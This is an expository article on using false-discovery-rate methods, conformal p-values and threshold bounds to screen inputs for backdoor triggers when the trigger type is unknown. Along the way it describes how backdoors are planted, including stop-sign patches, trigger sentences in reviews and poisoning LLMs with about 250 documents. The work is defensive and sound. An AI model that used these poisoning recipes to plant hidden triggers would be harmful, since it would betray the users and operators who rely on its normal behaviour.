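# False-discovery-rate control in backdoor detection when the trigger type is unknown

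## Backdoored inputs and the testing of many hypotheses at once

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when an input carries a particular signal, the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so its owner may use it for a long time without noticing the backdoor. One defence leaves the model unchanged and uses a detector to hold back inputs that seem to carry a trigger. In a busy service, the detector judges thousands of inputs a day and gets some of them wrong. False-discovery-rate control methods are statistical methods that bound the share of wrong decisions in such a batch. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed the best known of these methods for clinical trials and other studies that make many comparisons at once. Only some of the methods' guarantees carry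 over to backdoors, because the defender seldom knows what kind of trigger to expect.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Backdoors are usually planted through the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted one in a network that recognises U.S. traffic signs. They took training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, changed the label to "speed limit" and added the altered images to the training set. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network they trained without the altered images. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck to it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer who tests such a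 network on held-out pictures of ordinary signs has no reason to reject it, since none of those pictures contains the trigger.

The same method works on text. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, trained a classifier on 10,000 film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Before training, they inserted the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" at a random position in some of the negative reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. With 100 altered reviews, 1% of the training set, the classifier classified 82% of negative test reviews containing the sentence as positive. With 200, it misclassified 97%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed within half a percentage point of the clean model's 84.5%. A longer trigger sentence of fifteen words reached 95% with 100 altered reviews.

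Both systems are small and old by current standards, but large language models are open to the same attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added a fixed number of poisoned documents to the training text. Each document began as ordinary prose, continued with the trigger and ended in gibberish. A hundred documents did not produce a working backdoor, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, so a larger training set does not by itself protect a model from this attack.

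A trigger can be much subtler than a yellow square or a stock sentence. *SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for language models against four trigger types: a rare word such as "bf", Dai and Chen's sentence about the 3D movie, a writing style such as that of the Bible, and a syntactic pattern in which the sentence opens with a subordinate clause followed by a comma. Style and syntax triggers leave no fixed string to search for, and a reader would find nothing odd about one such sentence in isolation. A defender who has studied only rare-word attacks has little idea what scores a style attack will produce.

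### From an input to a score, and from a score to a decision

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) distinguishes model backdoor detection, which means determining whether a given model contains a backdoor, from sample backdoor detection, which means determining whether a given input would activate one. Screening inputs is sample backdoor detection. It requires the defender to make a similar decision about each of many inputs, so methods for multiple testing are useful for this task.

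A detector of this sort gives each input a score. Here a higher score always means a more suspicious input, even where the original paper uses the opposite scale. *STRIP* (2019) is an early and simple example. It makes several perturbed copies of an input, runs the model on each and uses Shannon entropy to measure how much the predictions vary. The entropy for one copy is −∑ *y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ, where *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the predicted class probabilities, and these values are summed over the copies and normalised. Perturbing a clean image usually makes the predictions vary, so the entropy is high. A strong trigger keeps the prediction on the attacker's chosen class, so the entropy falls towards zero. Because low entropy is suspicious, the score used here is the entropy with its sign flipped.

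Other scores are computed from the model's internal values, and Hu and colleagues use two of them. The first is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's internal representation of an input lies from those of clean inputs, allowing for the natural spread of the clean ones. The second measures how unusual the activations (the output values of individual neurons) are. Gu and colleagues provided early evidence that activations carry such a signal when they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present.

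The simplest decision rule flags every input whose score is above a threshold and accepts the rest. Choosing the threshold is hard because a score of 7.3 can't be interpreted without knowing which scores clean inputs get. The standard statistical method starts from a null hypothesis, a claim about the input that one holds until there is enough evidence against it, for example "this input is clean". The p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If 2% of clean inputs score 7.3 or higher, an input with that score has a p-value of 0.02 for the hypothesis that it is clean. When the null hypothesis is true, the probability that a valid p-value is at most *t* is no greater than *t*, for any level *t*. A defender who rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is at most 0.05 therefore wrongly rejects at most 5% of true null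 hypotheses on average.

*Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) describes a detector built this way. It runs each input through the original network and through a repaired copy whose internal activations have an upper limit, and it measures the margin, the winning class's lead over the others. The limit should shrink the margin for inputs with a trigger but leave it roughly unchanged for clean inputs. The detector fits a distribution such as a Gaussian to this statistic on a set of clean inputs, computes a p-value for each new input and flags the input if the p-value is below 0.005. In theory, it then falsely flags 0.5% of clean inputs. The paper notes that the real figure may differ because a defender usually has only a small clean set for estimating the distribution.

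### Why a fixed level is not enough

Even if the 0.5% were exact, a service that handles a million clean requests a day would produce about 5,000 false alarms a day. If twenty real attacks arrived the same day and the detector caught them all, more than 99% of the flags would still be false. The level of a test limits the false-alarm rate among clean inputs but does not limit the share of flags that are false. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that flags unusual transactions. Someone must review each flag by hand and perhaps call the customer, so the share of false flags directly affects the bank's costs.

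The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. This bounds the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false rejection in the batch. For a million inputs and a level of 0.05, each p-value would have to fall below 0.00000005, and few attacks will produce scores that extreme. Benjamini and Hochberg objected that this strictness is often unnecessary. A drug company screening many chemicals, for example, can tolerate some false leads if they remain a small fraction of its candidates. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed bounding that fraction instead.

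*R* is the number of hypotheses that a procedure rejects, and *V* is the number of those rejections that are wrong. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of *V/R*, where the fraction counts as zero if the procedure rejects nothing. Because the FDR is an average over repeated batches, a procedure with an FDR of 10% can have more than 10% wrong rejections in a given batch. The defender cannot observe *V* and so cannot tell which batches these are.

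When every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is wrong, so *V/R* equals one whenever the procedure rejects anything. The FDR is then the probability of making at least one rejection. For a defender who tests whether inputs are clean, an FDR of at most 10% means that the procedure flags no inputs on at least nine out of ten days without an attack.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The procedure, BH for short, takes *m* p-values and a target level *q*:

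1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank *i* its own threshold, *i* × *q* / *m*.
3. Find the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Reject the null hypotheses at ranks 1 to *k*. If no p-value meets its threshold, reject none.

Here it is for ten p-values at level 0.1, so that the thresholds rise in steps of 0.01.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? | Decision |
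|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | reject |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | reject |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no | reject |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes | reject |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.05 | yes | reject |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.06 | no | keep |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.07 | no | keep |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.08 | no | keep |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.09 | no | keep |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | no | keep |

The largest rank that passes is 5, so BH rejects five hypotheses. It rejects the third even though that hypothesis's p-value of 0.034 exceeds its threshold of 0.03. Working up from the smallest p-value and stopping at the first failure would reject only two hypotheses, as would the Bonferroni correction, which here uses a threshold of 0.01 for every hypothesis.

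Benjamini and Hochberg also present the procedure as a search for the best cut-off, which explains why the third hypothesis is rejected with the others. Rejecting every hypothesis with a p-value up to *t* produces at most *t* × *m* false rejections on average. Dividing this bound by the number of hypotheses actually rejected gives a rough upper estimate of the share of rejections that are wrong. A cut-off at 0.034 yields three rejections and an estimate of 0.34/3, or 11.3%, which is above *q*. A cut-off at 0.041 yields five rejections and an estimate of 0.41/5, or 8.2%. BH uses the cut-off with the most rejections among those whose estimate stays within *q*. The cut-off is therefore looser when a batch has many small p-values and moves towards the Bonferroni cut-off when it has hardly any.

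Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their procedure (BH) with a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments on 15 outcomes in 421 heart-attack patients. At level 0.05, Bonferroni rejected three null hypotheses. BH rejected those three and a fourth, on mortality, whose p-value of 0.0095 was below its threshold of 0.0133.

For independent test statistics, Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the FDR is at most *q* × *m*₀/*m*, where *m*₀ is the number of true null hypotheses. For example, if 80% of the null hypotheses are true and *q* is 0.1, the FDR is at most 8% rather than 10%. Their proof fixes the p-values of the false null hypotheses at arbitrary values, shows that the bound holds given those values, and then averages over them. The p-values of the false null hypotheses can therefore have any distribution and depend on one another. The theorem places conditions only on the p-values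 of the true null hypotheses, and this is its most important feature for backdoor detection.

P-values that a defender computes from one shared set of reference inputs are not independent. If the reference set has unusually low scores, all new inputs look a bit more suspicious than they should. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state that BH still keeps the FDR at or below *q* under a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset. The condition concerns any event that larger p-values can only make more likely, such as "all ten exceed 0.2". It requires that the probability of such an event, given the p-value of any true null hypothesis, never falls as that p-value rises. Roughly, the p-values may move up and down together but not in opposite directions. Conformal p-values, which rank each new score among the scores of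 a calibration set of inputs whose status is known, satisfy this condition under suitable assumptions.

### Four error rates on one batch

Papers on backdoor detection report several different error rates, some under the same name. The simplest way to tell them apart is to compute them all for one batch. For example, a batch might contain 800 clean inputs and 200 backdoored ones, and a detector might flag 150 of these 1,000 inputs.

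| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Backdoored | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

| Error rate | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | clean inputs the detector flags, as a share of all clean inputs | 40/800 | 5% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | clean inputs among the flagged ones | 40/150 | 27% |
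| False acceptance rate (FAR) | backdoored inputs among the accepted ones | 90/850 | 10.6% |
| Miss rate | backdoored inputs the detector accepts, as a share of all backdoored inputs | 90/200 | 45% |

Strictly, the FDR and the FAR are expectations over many batches, while the table shows the shares in a single batch. The detector's false positive rate looks excellent, but its miss rate looks poor. Anyone who takes "5% error" to mean that 95% of the flags are genuine is wrong by a wide margin.

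The term "false acceptance rate" (FAR) is used in two senses. In *STRIP* it is the probability that the detector takes a backdoored input for a benign one, which is the miss rate, 45% in the example. Hu and colleagues describe it similarly in their introduction, as the proportion of backdoored inputs that a defence mistakes for clean ones. Their formula, however, divides the number of accepted backdoored inputs by the number of all accepted inputs, which gives 10.6%. Their theorem and algorithm use the formula, and FAR has that meaning here.

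The FPR and the miss rate do not change with the mixture of clean and backdoored inputs, but the FDR and the FAR change a great deal. If the detector still has an FPR of 5% and a miss rate of 45%, but only 100 of 10,000 inputs are backdoored, it flags 495 clean inputs and 55 backdoored ones, so the FDR rises to 90%. It accepts 9,405 clean inputs and 45 backdoored ones, so the FAR falls to about 0.5%, even though the detector is no better at catching attacks. A defender who accepted every input in that stream would have an FAR of 1% and a miss rate of 100%. Keeping the FAR below 10% therefore requires no detection unless backdoored inputs make up at least a tenth of the stream.

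### "Clean" or "backdoored" as the null hypothesis

BH bounds the share of wrong rejections. What a rejection amounts to depends on the null hypothesis, and a defender can choose between two.

If the null hypothesis is "this input is clean", rejecting it means flagging the input, and a wrong rejection is a false alarm, so BH bounds the FDR as defined in the table. Computing the p-values requires knowing how clean inputs score, which a defender can estimate from a calibration set of clean data. Bates and colleagues detect outliers this way. Their null hypothesis is that a new point comes from the same distribution as a clean reference set, and the calculation uses no examples of outliers. Most published backdoor detectors also calibrate this way. *IDEA* (2026), a paper on backdoors in agents that operate graphical user interfaces, compares six earlier detectors, all of which need only clean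 data for calibration.

If the null hypothesis is instead "this input is backdoored", rejecting it means accepting the input as clean. A wrong rejection lets an attack through, and BH bounds the FAR. Letting an attack through is the error that matters for a bank that uses a language model to help approve loans, an example from Hu and colleagues. But the p-value is now the probability that a backdoored input would score as low as the observed input or lower. To compute it, the defender has to know how backdoored inputs score, and clean data contain no information about that, so the calibration set has to consist of backdoored inputs.

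The choice of null hypothesis matters because the 1995 theorem places conditions on the p-values of true null hypotheses but not on the distribution of the others. If the null hypothesis is "clean", the backdoored inputs are false nulls and their p-values can have any distribution, so a new type of trigger cannot by itself push the FDR above its bound. If the null hypothesis is "backdoored", the backdoored inputs are true nulls, and the proof requires their p-values to be valid. The bound on the FAR may then not hold if the real attack scores differently from the attacks in the calibration set.

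Suppose clean inputs mostly score between 0 and 4, and the defender has collected 99 inputs with rare-word triggers, all of which score between 6 and 10. A new input has a trigger style the defender has never seen, and it scores 3. If the null hypothesis is "backdoored", the p-value is 0.01 because none of the 99 known attacks scored that low, so a test at level 0.05 accepts the input as clean. If the null hypothesis is "clean", the p-value is large and the detector does not flag the input. The attack gets through in both cases, but testing against "clean" gives a guarantee only about the flagged inputs, and that guarantee still holds. Testing against "backdoored" was supposed to ensure that few accepted inputs would be attacks, which is no longer true if a stream of these inputs arrives.

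Failing to reject the hypothesis that an input is clean is also not evidence that it is clean. A large p-value shows only that the score is not unusual for a clean input. If a detector's score does not depend on the trigger, the detector will still meet its bound on false alarms but miss nearly every attack, and more clean calibration data will not reveal the problem.

Hu and colleagues grant that existing FDR methods could be adapted to bound the FAR if the defender had a calibration set of known backdoor samples. They argue, however, that a defender often cannot anticipate which type of attack an adversary will use, which makes it "infeasible to curate representative backdoor samples for calibration". Their method, SAFER, therefore tries to bound the FAR from clean calibration data and the unlabelled test inputs.

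The claim is plausible, but they assert it in their introduction without testing it, and it depends mostly on the samples being "representative". Samples of old attacks are easy to make because the recipes are public, but nothing guarantees that the next attack will score like them. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), a paper on data that pair images with text, tries to find attack samples in the suspect data itself. Its first stage sorts the pairs into confidently poisoned, confidently benign and undecided ones, and its second stage tests the undecided pairs using the confidently poisoned ones as the reference set. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess the trigger beforehand, but the poisoned pairs that the first stage left undecided may not score like those it classified confidently.

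The method of Bates and colleagues needs no attack samples to bound the share of false alarms among flagged inputs. Hu and colleagues also go too far when they write that existing methods for controlled selection, including this one, require known backdoored samples. That holds only if the aim is to bound the share of attacks among accepted inputs.

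## Flagging inputs with clean data alone

The activation-clipping detector computes its p-values from a fitted curve such as a Gaussian. These p-values are wrong wherever the curve fits badly, and the fit is hardest to check in the tail, where the small p-values come from. Bates and colleagues use ranks instead of a fitted curve, so their p-values are valid whatever distribution the clean scores have.

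### The conformal p-value

The defender splits the clean data into two parts. One part helps to build the score, for example by providing the centre and spread of clean representations for a Mahalanobis distance. The other part is the calibration set, and its *n* inputs must play no role in building the score. The conformal p-value of a new input *x* with score *s*(*x*) is

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1).

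If 19 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02.

These p-values are valid because of exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test inputs does not change their joint distribution. If a new input is clean, it is therefore equally likely to take any rank, from the highest score to the lowest, among the 1,000 inputs made up of itself and the 999 calibration inputs. Its p-value is at most 0.02 only if it ranks in the top 20, which has a probability of 2%. Ties can only make the p-value larger. The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that outscored the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, even though one clean input in a thousand does so by chance.

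This argument holds whatever the score measures. Even random scores would give valid p-values, though they would flag attacks no more often than clean inputs. Similarly, Angelopoulos and colleagues note that conformal prediction, a related technique that puts error margins around a model's predictions, keeps its guarantee even if the model fits the data extremely poorly, but that the margins may then be too wide to be useful.

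### One calibration set for the whole batch

Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are slightly positively correlated. Bates and colleagues calculate that the correlation between the p-values of any two clean inputs is 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the size of the calibration set. For a calibration set of 1,000, that is about 0.001.

Even such a small correlation can invalidate a test that adds up evidence over the whole batch. A defender who only wants to know whether a batch contains any attack might use Fisher's combination test, which sums −2 log *p* over all inputs and raises an alarm if the total is too large. Bates and colleagues show that, with three test inputs per calibration input, a Fisher test at a nominal level of 5% raises an alarm in about 20.5% of batches without outliers, and that this rate approaches 50% as the ratio grows. They also derive a corrected version of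 the test.

BH needs no correction. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have the positive dependence described earlier, and a 2001 theorem by Benjamini and Yekutieli then keeps the FDR within its bound. The proof is short enough to follow in outline. Suppose BH runs at level *q* on *m* inputs, *m*₀ of them clean, and flags *R*. It flags clean input *i* exactly when *p*ᵢ ≤ *qR*/*m*, and this adds 1/*R* to the share of false flags. If *R* always had the same value *k*, the average contribution of input *i* would be at most

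(1/*k*) × (*qk*/*m*) = *q*/*m*.

Adding this up over the clean inputs gives *q* × *m*₀/*m*.

In reality *R* varies, and the bound could fail if a clean input tended to have a small p-value just when BH flagged little else, since one false flag would then be a large share of the total. Positive dependence rules this out because when one clean input has a small p-value, the other p-values tend to be small too, so *R* tends to be large and the false flag is a smaller share of the total. The average contribution of input *i* is at most *q*/*m* times the sum over *k* of P(*R* = *k* | *p*ᵢ ≤ *qk*/*m*). If the condition were the same in every term, these probabilities could not add up to more than one. The condition loosens as *k* grows, but under positive dependence this can only make a small *R* more likely, which keeps the sum at or below one.

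The bound is also nearly tight. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, independently proved that the FDR equals *q* × *m*₀/*m* whenever *q*(*n* + 1)/*m* is a whole number. With 9,999 calibration inputs, 1,000 test inputs (900 of them clean), and *q* = 0.1, the FDR is exactly 9%.

### Why an unforeseen trigger cannot break the bound

The proof sums over clean inputs only. Backdoored inputs affect the sum through *R*, and the bound holds for any distribution of *R*. Bates and colleagues require the clean inputs in the calibration set and in the batch to be exchangeable and mutually independent, but they allow outliers to depend on one another. Mary and Roquain also prove their bounds for outliers with any distribution.

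The defender can still miss inputs that carry an unforeseen trigger. Bates and colleagues ran one procedure on seven standard outlier-detection data sets, none of which involves backdoors. The results for four of them show how much detection can vary under the same guarantee. They scored points with an isolation forest, which rates a point as unusual if a few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. The target FDR was 0.2, and a tenth of the test points were outliers.

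| Data set | Average FDR | Share of outliers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.196 | 98% |
| Credit card | 0.191 | 68% |
| Mammography | 0.187 | 18% |
| ALOI | 0.025 | 0% |

The procedure kept its promise on ALOI as well as on Shuttle, because outliers that resemble ordinary points cannot make ordinary points look unusual.

Changes in clean traffic can cause false alarms, because the null hypothesis is that an input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, which is not quite the same as carrying no trigger. Suppose a defender calibrates on English film reviews and a customer starts to send Spanish ones. BH may flag every Spanish review. Under the theorem, these flags are correct, since the reviews come from another distribution, but the defender will consider them false alarms. The calibration set must also be free of backdoored inputs, which would undermine the p-values.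 The defender therefore needs to know a lot about normal use for the guarantee to hold, even though it requires no knowledge of the attack.

### Average users and unlucky users

The validity described so far is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all the calibration sets a defender might have drawn. A real defender has one calibration set and reuses it. If the scores in that set are unusually low, clean inputs will look too suspicious for as long as it is in use.

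For a single test at level α, the false positive rate varies with the calibration set. With *n* calibration inputs, it follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and *n* + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. The ratio of its standard deviation to its mean is roughly 1/√(*n*α). With 1,000 calibration inputs, this ratio is about 10% at a level of 0.1 and about 32% at a level of 0.01. Small p-values, which matter most for BH, are therefore the least reliable.

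Bates and colleagues simulated the FDR for 100 users. Each user received 1,000 clean points for training a score, another 1,000 for calibration, and 100 test batches of 1,000 points, 10% of them outliers. Each then applied BH at level 0.1. Averaged over all users, the FDR stayed within 0.1, as the theorem guarantees. But more than one user in ten had an FDR above 0.1 when averaged over that user's 100 batches. Further simulations showed that marginal p-values keep individual users' FDR within the target level only if the calibration set is very large.

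Their remedy is to enlarge the p-values. The defender chooses a small probability δ and applies a fixed function to each marginal p-value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set then yields p-values that are valid at every level at once, a property Bates and colleagues call calibration-conditional validity. The function comes from an upper limit on how far the ranked scores of a random sample can differ from their expected positions, and it needs no information about the scores themselves. For *n* = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, to about 0.0046. In the simulation, the enlarged p-values kept the FDR within 0.1 for at least 90% of users.

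This protection reduces detection by an amount that depends on the data. On the mammography data, with a target FDR of 0.2, replacing marginal p-values with the enlarged ones lowered the 90th percentile of FDR across calibration sets from 0.286 to 0.17, but it also lowered the share of outliers flagged from 18% to 6%. On the credit-card data, the same percentile fell from 0.228 to 0.202, and the share flagged fell only from 68% to 61%. A company that installs one detector and relies on it for a year has good reason to accept fewer detections, at least if its detector separates attacks from clean inputs as well as the credit-card detector separates fraud from legitimate transactions.

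### How many clean inputs a defender needs

A conformal p-value can never be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), however extreme the input. To flag *k* inputs, BH needs *k* p-values at or below *qk*/*m*. Flagging *k* inputs is therefore possible only if

*n* + 1 ≥ *m* / (*qk*).

For a batch of 1,000 inputs and a level of 0.1, this gives the following minimum sizes.

| Inputs to flag | Largest p-value BH allows | Clean calibration inputs needed |
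|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 9,999 |

These are best cases, in which every attack outscores the entire calibration set. Suppose a defender has 999 calibration inputs and a batch contains ten attacks. If all ten outscore the calibration set, each has a p-value of 0.001 and BH flags them all. If one of them instead scores just below the highest calibration input, its p-value is 0.002, and the other nine still have 0.001. The BH threshold is 0.0009 at rank 9 and 0.001 at rank 10, so BH flags nothing unless enough clean inputs also have very small p-values.

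Mary and Roquain show that this limit applies to other procedures as well as BH. They compare BH using a clean sample with an ideal version that knows the distribution of clean scores exactly. BH with a clean sample comes close to the ideal once *n* reaches about *m*/(*qk*), where *k* is the number of outliers that the ideal version would detect. If there may be only one such outlier, *n* must be about *m*/*q*. With far fewer clean inputs, no procedure that sees only the test scores and the clean sample can both bound the FDR and always detect nearly as many outliers as the ideal. They prove these boundaries up to a constant factor, which appeared to be about one in their experiments. When outliers are plentiful, they found that five or ten clean points can be enough, regardless of the size of the batch.

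Backdoor attacks are probably rare. At level 0.1, the service with a million requests a day and twenty attacks would need about 500,000 clean calibration inputs, and the attacks would have to outscore practically all of them. Splitting the day into 1,000 batches of 1,000 lowers the requirement to 9,999 clean inputs, enough to flag a single attack in a batch, but the FDR is then guaranteed to be at most 10% only within each batch, not over the whole day. If the twenty attacks fall into different batches, 980 batches contain no attack. By Mary and Roquain's exact formula, each of these has a 10% chance of at least one false flag, so about 98 of them will produce false alarms. Even if the detector catches all twenty attacks, more than four in five of the day's flags will be false.

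The enlarged p-values of Bates and colleagues require even more clean inputs. The smallest possible p-value is about 4.6/*n* for δ = 0.1, so flagging ten attacks in a batch of 1,000 takes about 4,600 clean inputs, and flagging one takes about 46,000.

### Learning the score from the batch under test

More clean data cannot help if the score does not respond to the trigger. Bates and colleagues learn their score from clean data alone, so it can measure only how unusual an input is in general. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, proposed a procedure called AdaDetect that also learns from the unlabelled inputs under test:

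1. Set aside part of the clean data as a pure sample, and mix the rest, which will later serve as the calibration set, with the test batch.
2. Train a classifier to tell the pure sample from the mixture.
3. Use the classifier's estimated probability that an input belongs to the mixture as its score.
4. Compute conformal p-values for the test inputs from the scores of the calibration inputs, and apply BH.

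Only the mixture contains outliers, so a classifier can separate it from the clean data only by learning how outliers differ from clean inputs. The clean inputs in the mixture make this harder, but Marandon and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier still ranks inputs in the best order for detecting outliers.

The p-values remain valid even though the classifier trains on the test inputs, because calibration and test inputs have the same label during training. Swapping a calibration input with a clean test input would leave the classifier unchanged, so their scores remain exchangeable. The FDR bound holds even if the classifier is poor, and it still requires no assumption about what the outliers look like.

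The gain in detections can be large. Marandon and colleagues used 5,000 clean points, 1,000 of them for calibration, and test batches of 1,000 points that included 100 outliers, at a target FDR of 0.1. On the shuttle data, the method of Bates and colleagues with an isolation forest detected 45% of outliers, and AdaDetect with a random forest detected 99%. On the credit-card data, they detected 39% and 85%. On images of handwritten digits, a convolutional network that learned only from clean images detected 3% of outliers, and AdaDetect with a convolutional network detected 93%. The choice of classifier mattered, since AdaDetect with a random forest also detected only 3% on the digits. The average FDR was at or below 0.1 in every case.

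For a defender who cannot name the trigger in advance, AdaDetect is the most promising of the methods that need only clean data, but it is unlikely to bring the same gains against rare attacks. In the experiments, a tenth of each test batch consisted of outliers, which gave the classifier 100 examples to learn from. Marandon and colleagues prove that detection is near-optimal only if outliers are not too sparse, and twenty attacks among a million requests would hardly change the classifier. An attacker who sends one backdoored input a week would also give it very few examples to learn from.

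### Bounds for the batch at hand

The FDR is an average over batches, so a defender who has just flagged 50 inputs can't learn from it how many of those 50 are false alarms. The defender must also choose the BH level in advance. If they run BH at 0.05, get too few flags and try again at 0.1, the guarantee no longer holds.

Song, Jin and Candès (2026) address both problems in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*. They bound the false discovery proportion, the actual share *V*/*R* of false flags in one batch, for every possible threshold at once. The joint distribution of clean inputs' conformal p-values depends only on the numbers of calibration inputs and clean test inputs, so they can simulate it without knowing the data or the score. From many simulated batches, they compute a curve *G*(*t*) such that, with a probability of 90% for example, the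 share of p-values at or below *t* in an all-clean batch stays under *G*(*t*) for every *t*. With the same probability, the number of false flags at every threshold *t* is at most *m* × *G*(*t*), and dividing this by the number of inputs flagged bounds the false discovery proportion. If *m* × *G*(*t*) is 12 at some threshold and the detector flags 40 inputs there, the bound is 30%.

The method again requires no model of the outliers. The proof replaces their p-values with imaginary clean ones, which can only increase the number of p-values that the curve has to cover. Song and colleagues allow each outlier to come from a different, arbitrary distribution, so the bound still holds when a batch contains several trigger types. They then tighten the bound by estimating an upper limit on the number of clean inputs in the batch and by using the fact that flagging five more inputs can add at most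 five false alarms.

In a simulation with 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 test points, 10% of them outliers, the bound held at all thresholds in 96 of 100 runs, above the target of 90. A security team with time to review 50 alerts could take the 50 highest scores and read off the bound for that cutoff, or look at the whole curve before deciding how many to review. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bound for all thresholds can be loose at any single one, including the threshold that BH would choose. The 90% probability is over random draws of both the calibration set and the test batch, so a defender who reuses an unlucky calibration set will see the bound fail more than 10% of the time.

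### A detector that flags nothing

All these bounds concern only flagged inputs, so a procedure that flags nothing has an FDR of zero and accepts every attack. Marandon and colleagues also tested the method of Bates and colleagues with a score from a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the clean training points. On four of six data sets, both its FDR and its detection rate were 0.00, although every batch of 1,000 contained 100 outliers. If those outliers had been backdoored inputs, the miss rate would have been 100% and one accepted input in ten would have been an attack. The defender would have seen no alerts, the same as on a day without attacks.

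## Bounding the false-positive rate of a backdoor detector

The BH cut-off depends on all the p-values in a batch, so a defender can't apply it until the whole batch has arrived. A service that has to answer each request immediately needs a threshold fixed in advance, and the natural quantity to bound with such a threshold is the false positive rate (FPR).

### A threshold with a safety margin

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, consider a defender who receives a finished model and cannot see its training data or change its parameters. The defender can read the model's internal representation of any input and has a small set of clean inputs, by default 1,000, from the same distribution as the clean training data.

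Xian and colleagues' null hypothesis is that some feature of the new input, such as its internal representation, follows the same distribution as it does for clean inputs. The alternative is that it does not. They avoid the more specific alternative that the input follows the backdoor distribution, since the defender doesn't know that distribution. They remark that nobody can prove anything about detection power, the share of backdoored inputs that a detector flags, without some assumption about the backdoor distribution. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* later supported this with impossibility theorems.

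The FPR, on the other hand, depends only on clean inputs. The defender chooses a target α and a violation rate δ, the accepted probability of drawing a clean set so unlucky that the real FPR exceeds α. With *n* clean inputs, the threshold is the score below which the following share of the clean set falls:

1 − α + √( ln(2/δ) / (2*n*) ).

The square root is a safety margin from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the distribution of scores in a random sample can differ from the true distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than this margin at any score. When this holds, the true share of clean inputs below the threshold is at least 1 − α, so the detector flags at most a share α of clean traffic. The guarantee applies to the particular clean set the defender has, like the calibration-conditional guarantee of Bates and colleagues.

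For 1,000 clean inputs and a violation rate of 0.05, the margin is √(3.689/2,000), or about 0.043. A defender who wants an FPR of at most 5% must set the threshold at about the 99.3rd percentile of the clean scores, so that only seven of the 1,000 clean inputs score above it. If the target is 1%, the margin is larger than the target, so the rule uses the highest clean score as the threshold and the theorem gives no guarantee.

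Much of this caution is unnecessary. The inequality covers every possible threshold at once, but the defender uses only one. The FPR at a single threshold follows a beta distribution, as explained above. By that calculation, setting the threshold at the 39th-highest of 1,000 clean scores, near the 96th percentile, is enough to keep the FPR within 5% with 95% probability. The stricter cut-off produces fewer detections without improving the stated guarantee.

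### A score for an unknown trigger

The bound holds for any score, provided the clean scores are independent and identically distributed, so the choice of score determines how many attacks the detector catches. Xian and colleagues derive their score from an idealised setting in which the defender can work out the trigger from the model.

In this setting, clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ. The model is linear and assigns an input *x* to the target class when θᵀ*x* > 0. The trigger adds a fixed vector γ to the input, and the defender knows its length *c* but not its direction. The share of triggered inputs that reach the target class is

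Φ( γᵀθ / √(θᵀΣθ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Only the numerator depends on the trigger, and for a fixed length it is largest when γ points in the same direction as θ. If the attacker has chosen the most effective trigger, it must be *c*θ/‖θ‖. For example, suppose θ is (3, 4), Σ is the identity matrix and *c* is 2. The best trigger is then (1.2, 1.6), which sends 97.7% of inputs to the target class. A trigger of the same length in another direction, (2, 0), sends only 88.5% there.

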